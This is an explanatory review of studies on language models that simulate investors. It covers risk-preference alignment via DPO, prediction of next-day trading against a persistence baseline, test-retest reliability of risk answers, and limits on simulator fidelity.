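### Training a model on its own guesses

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether models can infer someone's attitude to risk from a general description. A large model wrote 400 personas, half of them men and half women. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then did three tasks for each persona:

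- Classify the persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men.
- Split $10 between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. On average, Llama put $6.33 in the fund for men and $5.11 for women.
- Choose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts. One gamble paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise.

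Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices in the third task and found nearly the same parameters for male and female personas. The personas Llama had labeled cautious gambled like all the others. Llama's loss aversion was about 0.5 for both sexes, so losses counted for half as much as gains, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people.

The alignment method uses direct preference optimization. For each persona, it pairs a statement that fits the model's own classification from the first task with one that doesn't. For example, if the model classified a persona as risk-seeking, it learns to prefer a statement about the thrill of gambling to one about choosing lower-risk options.

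Liu and colleagues tested the result on new personas, written to have four different attitudes. The table gives Llama's loss aversion.

| Persona's intended attitude | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Bold about gains, cautious about losses | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Cautious about gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 |

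Before training, the thoroughly cautious personas were less loss-averse than the thoroughly bold ones, and training corrected that order. But all four groups still gave losses less weight than gains, and attitudes to gains hardly changed in either model. OLMo's loss aversion also moved in the right direction, but by at most 0.05.

None of the labels came from people. Research has found that women are more risk-averse than men on average, but a model trained on labels that mark nearly every woman as risk-averse learns a stereotype. The method makes a model's choices more consistent with its own guess about someone, which helps only if the guess is right.

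### Predicting the next day's trades

In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could predict what a particular person would do on a particular day. To check the predictions against what people did, they recruited 80 volunteers, who traded US shares and funds with virtual money under real market conditions, and recorded their activity for three months. The User-Sim Index, by contrast, compares the average behaviour of simulated and real customers.

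When the market closes, the model receives four kinds of information:

- a profile of the person's earlier behaviour, such as how long they usually hold an investment;
- their trades and other activity on the platform over the last seven trading days;
- their current holdings;
- the state of the market.

It then predicts whether the person will trade on the next trading day. If it expects a trade, it also predicts whether they will buy, sell or do both, names up to five assets for each side, and explains its prediction. After that day, the person's real activity is added to the inputs and the model predicts the following day.

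In one example, the participant had placed 73 orders in seven sessions and looked at a fund called RKLX 36 times. The model predicted that the participant would both buy and sell, with RKLX at the top of both lists.

This rolling protocol keeps future data out of the model's input. It also makes the task easier than running a simulation, because every prediction starts from what the person actually did. A simulated investor used to train an adviser would have to continue from its own earlier trades, so one wrong prediction could lead to others.

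#### Why accuracy misleads

The study scored 1,239 predictions of whether a participant would trade on a given day. Participants traded in 307 of these cases, about one in four, so a program that always predicts "no trade" is right 75% of the time without using any information about the participants.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving trading days and days without trades equal weight, even if one kind is rarer. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of day. The F1 score for trading days combines the share of real trading days that the model found with the share of its predicted trading days that were real.

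| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Trading days found, of 307 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.18% | 66.2% | 107 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.05% | 71.2% | 182 | 147 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.60% | 65.3% | 235 | 317 |
| Always "no trade" | 75.22% | 42.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Same as the day before | 79.82% | 71.5% | 159 | 102 |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the most accurate of the seven models, mainly because it seldom predicted a trade. It missed almost two thirds of the days when investors traded. GPT-5.6-Luna predicted trades on 26.6% of days, close to the true 24.8%, but it missed two in five of the days when investors traded, and nearly half of its trade predictions were wrong.

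The last row shows the persistence rule, which predicts a trade if the person traded on the previous trading day and no trade otherwise. It was right on eight more of the 1,239 days than GPT-5.6-Sol. That lead is too small to show that the rule is better, but He and colleagues found no model that reliably beat it.

The rule does well partly because some people trade almost every day and others hardly ever trade, and it will usually be right about both. It always fails when a person starts trading after a quiet day or stops after an active one, so those are the days when a better model of the person's behavior could improve on it.

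#### Direction, assets and returns

Participants often bought and sold on the same day. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports 127 trading days with both purchases and sales, 109 with only purchases and 71 with only sales.

The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, predicted the right combination on 129 of the 307 trading days, or 42%. Always answering "both" would have been right on 127. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, which also had to recognise that a trade was coming, while the fixed answer assumes one. On the 235 trading days when the model did recognise this, it predicted the right combination 55% of the time. Days with only sales were the hardest, and no model got more than six of the 71 right.

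He and colleagues counted an asset prediction as a success if the person really traded at least one of the up to five assets the model named. The best results were 40.7% on days with purchases and 42.9% on days with sales. The scoring only allowed assets from a list of the person's holdings, recent trades and recent views. On 27% of buying days, that list contained nothing the person bought, so some failures were hard to avoid. On selling days, the list contained a right answer 92% of the time, so most failures came from the models not picking it.

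Even 42.9% may overstate the models' skill. If someone sells one of ten holdings, five random guesses will include it half the time. The study compares activity predictions with the persistence rule but has no similarly simple comparison for assets, so it is hard to say how well the models could predict people's choices.

He and colleagues also ran simulated portfolios from the same starting point as the real ones. The simulator chose what to buy and sell, and trade sizes came from each person's own habits. Participants B and C had similar macro-F1 scores for activity, 0.65 and 0.63, but the simulation came much closer to B's actual return. B's real portfolio gained 1.7% and the simulated one gained 3.5%, while C's real portfolio gained 11.0% and the simulated one lost 8.4%.

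This shows that correctly predicting when someone trades can tell us almost nothing about their returns. It doesn't show how often that happens, because He and colleagues picked a few participants with good records and fairly well-predicted activity. B's small gap is also weak evidence of a good simulation, since two quite different portfolios can have similar returns by chance.

#### What the predictions depended on

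He and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and reran the predictions to find out which kinds mattered. Without the recent trades, accuracy on whether a person would trade fell by 23.5 percentage points (95% interval 13.7 to 33.0), which put the model well below the program that always answers "no trade". Removing any other kind of information changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The model was apparently following something close to the persistence rule.

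Removing the long-term profile reversed only 6.7% of the predictions about whether someone would trade, but it changed 60.4% of the asset lists. Reordering a list counted as changing it, so some of these changes are trivial, and the changed lists were not necessarily worse.

When participants who had only checked an asset's price began researching it, they were 3.9 percentage points more likely to trade it the next day, after adjustment for their holdings and earlier activity. He et al. do not conclude that the research caused the trades, because growing interest in an asset could lead to both and their statistical checks failed to rule this out.

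Finally, each participant rated one of the model's explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for how well it matched their general strategy and 2.43 for how well it matched their reasons for the specific decision. On strategy, 45 of the 80 gave a 4 or 5. On the specific decision, only 12 gave a 4 and nobody gave a 5.

The low score for specific decisions may partly reflect wrong predictions, because an explanation of a sale can hardly match the reasons of someone who bought. People's accounts of their own reasons can also be unreliable. But the ratings fit the other results. A profile may accurately say that someone rotates quickly between short-term positions without showing which position they will sell tomorrow.

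The participants had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them trade more often or more boldly. There were only 80 of them, with about 15 scored days each, in one stretch of the market. Only one model's explanations were rated, and each participant saw just one explanation. The study also did not go beyond prediction to test whether an adviser trained on these simulated investors would serve real ones badly.

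### Asking the same person twice

When a simulator's answer differs from a person's, the simulator may be wrong about the person, or the person may have given an answer they would not repeat. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing surveys to measure how often people change their answers about risk.

In the first survey, the same people in 3,712 US households said how much financial risk they would take, on a four-level scale, in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different level, and the two answers had a correlation of 0.47. The financial crisis in between must have changed some minds, but the average answer barely moved, so people did not all become more cautious. In the second survey, 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated themselves from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between. The correlation was 0.57,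 and 36% moved by at least two points.

These changes matter because language models rely heavily on the answer. Using 1,000 artificial client profiles, Ross and Lo (2026) found in *One Size Fits None* that a model's investment advice can depend on just one or two features of a client, even when the model acknowledges the others. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the main feature is the client's stated risk tolerance.

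Bakshi and colleagues therefore asked seven models to advise 800 of the American households twice, once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer. Age, income, wealth and everything else stayed the same. The recommended share of stocks changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

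#### How far an answer should count

Some movement is reasonable, since a new answer does carry information. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a standard formula from psychological testing. Let $x$ be the person's answer and $m$ the answer that their age, income and other facts would predict. The best estimate of their real attitude is

$$\hat t = m + \lambda (x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

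where $\rho$ is the correlation between repeated answers and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain. With $\rho$ = 0.47 and $R^2$ = 0.21, $\lambda$ is 0.33. If the facts suggest level 2 and the person answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33.

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. This estimate uses the advice a model gives when told the answer is very reliable as the benchmark for how attitude should affect its portfolios, and it counts every change of answer as error. If the answer's reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, most models would still overreact, but only by 30% to 50%.

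A simulated investor built from one answer about risk has the same weakness. If the developer had asked the same person two years later, the simulated investor could have been willing to take noticeably more or less risk.

### How close a simulator could get

The same reasoning gives a rough limit on fidelity. Suppose each answer is a person's real attitude plus a random error. A simulator that knew everyone's attitude exactly would still miss the errors, so its correlation with their recorded answers would be

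$$\sqrt{\rho}.$$

That limit is 0.69 for the American survey and 0.75 for the Swiss and German one, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.6 would be closer to its limit than it looks. As with repeated judgements of the same robot clips, people's agreement with themselves is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. If some of the changes in people's answers were real, the answers are more reliable than the correlations suggest and the limit is higher.

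The limit also depends on what the simulator has to match. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of people's attitude to risk. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The formula then gives limits of 0.78 and 0.50. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, so a simulator could reproduce someone's questionnaire answers perfectly and still mispredict their choices between lotteries.

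Simulators can predict people's opinions with accuracy fairly close to people's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5, given the interviews and survey answers, correctly predicted 72.8% of the answers it had not seen. People gave the same answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Always picking the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a similar difference between simulations (71.7%) and people answering again (81.7%) in another group.

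Choices about money were harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' five economic games, played for real money, the simulations were no closer to individuals' choices than a guess of the average, and the long interviews did not help. People's own choices when they repeated the games were clearly closer. The games were about sharing and trust, not investment, but the results suggest that a model that predicts someone's opinions may not predict what they do with their money.

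He and colleagues have no such benchmark, because a participant can't experience the same trading day twice. The persistence rule's 79.8% may be far below the limit or fairly close to it. An experiment could estimate that limit by replaying past market days, as Li and colleagues did at Harvard, and showing some of them to the same people again after a long enough gap.

A developer can raise the limit by asking the person being simulated more questions. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that averaging three equally good questions would increase reliability from 0.47 to 0.73.

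A simulated client used to train an adviser should probably change its answers sometimes, though, because otherwise the adviser can't learn to ask whether a change was intended. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues had the adviser ask one clarifying question when a client's answer differed from their previous one. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 when the adviser didn't ask first. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice still followed it.
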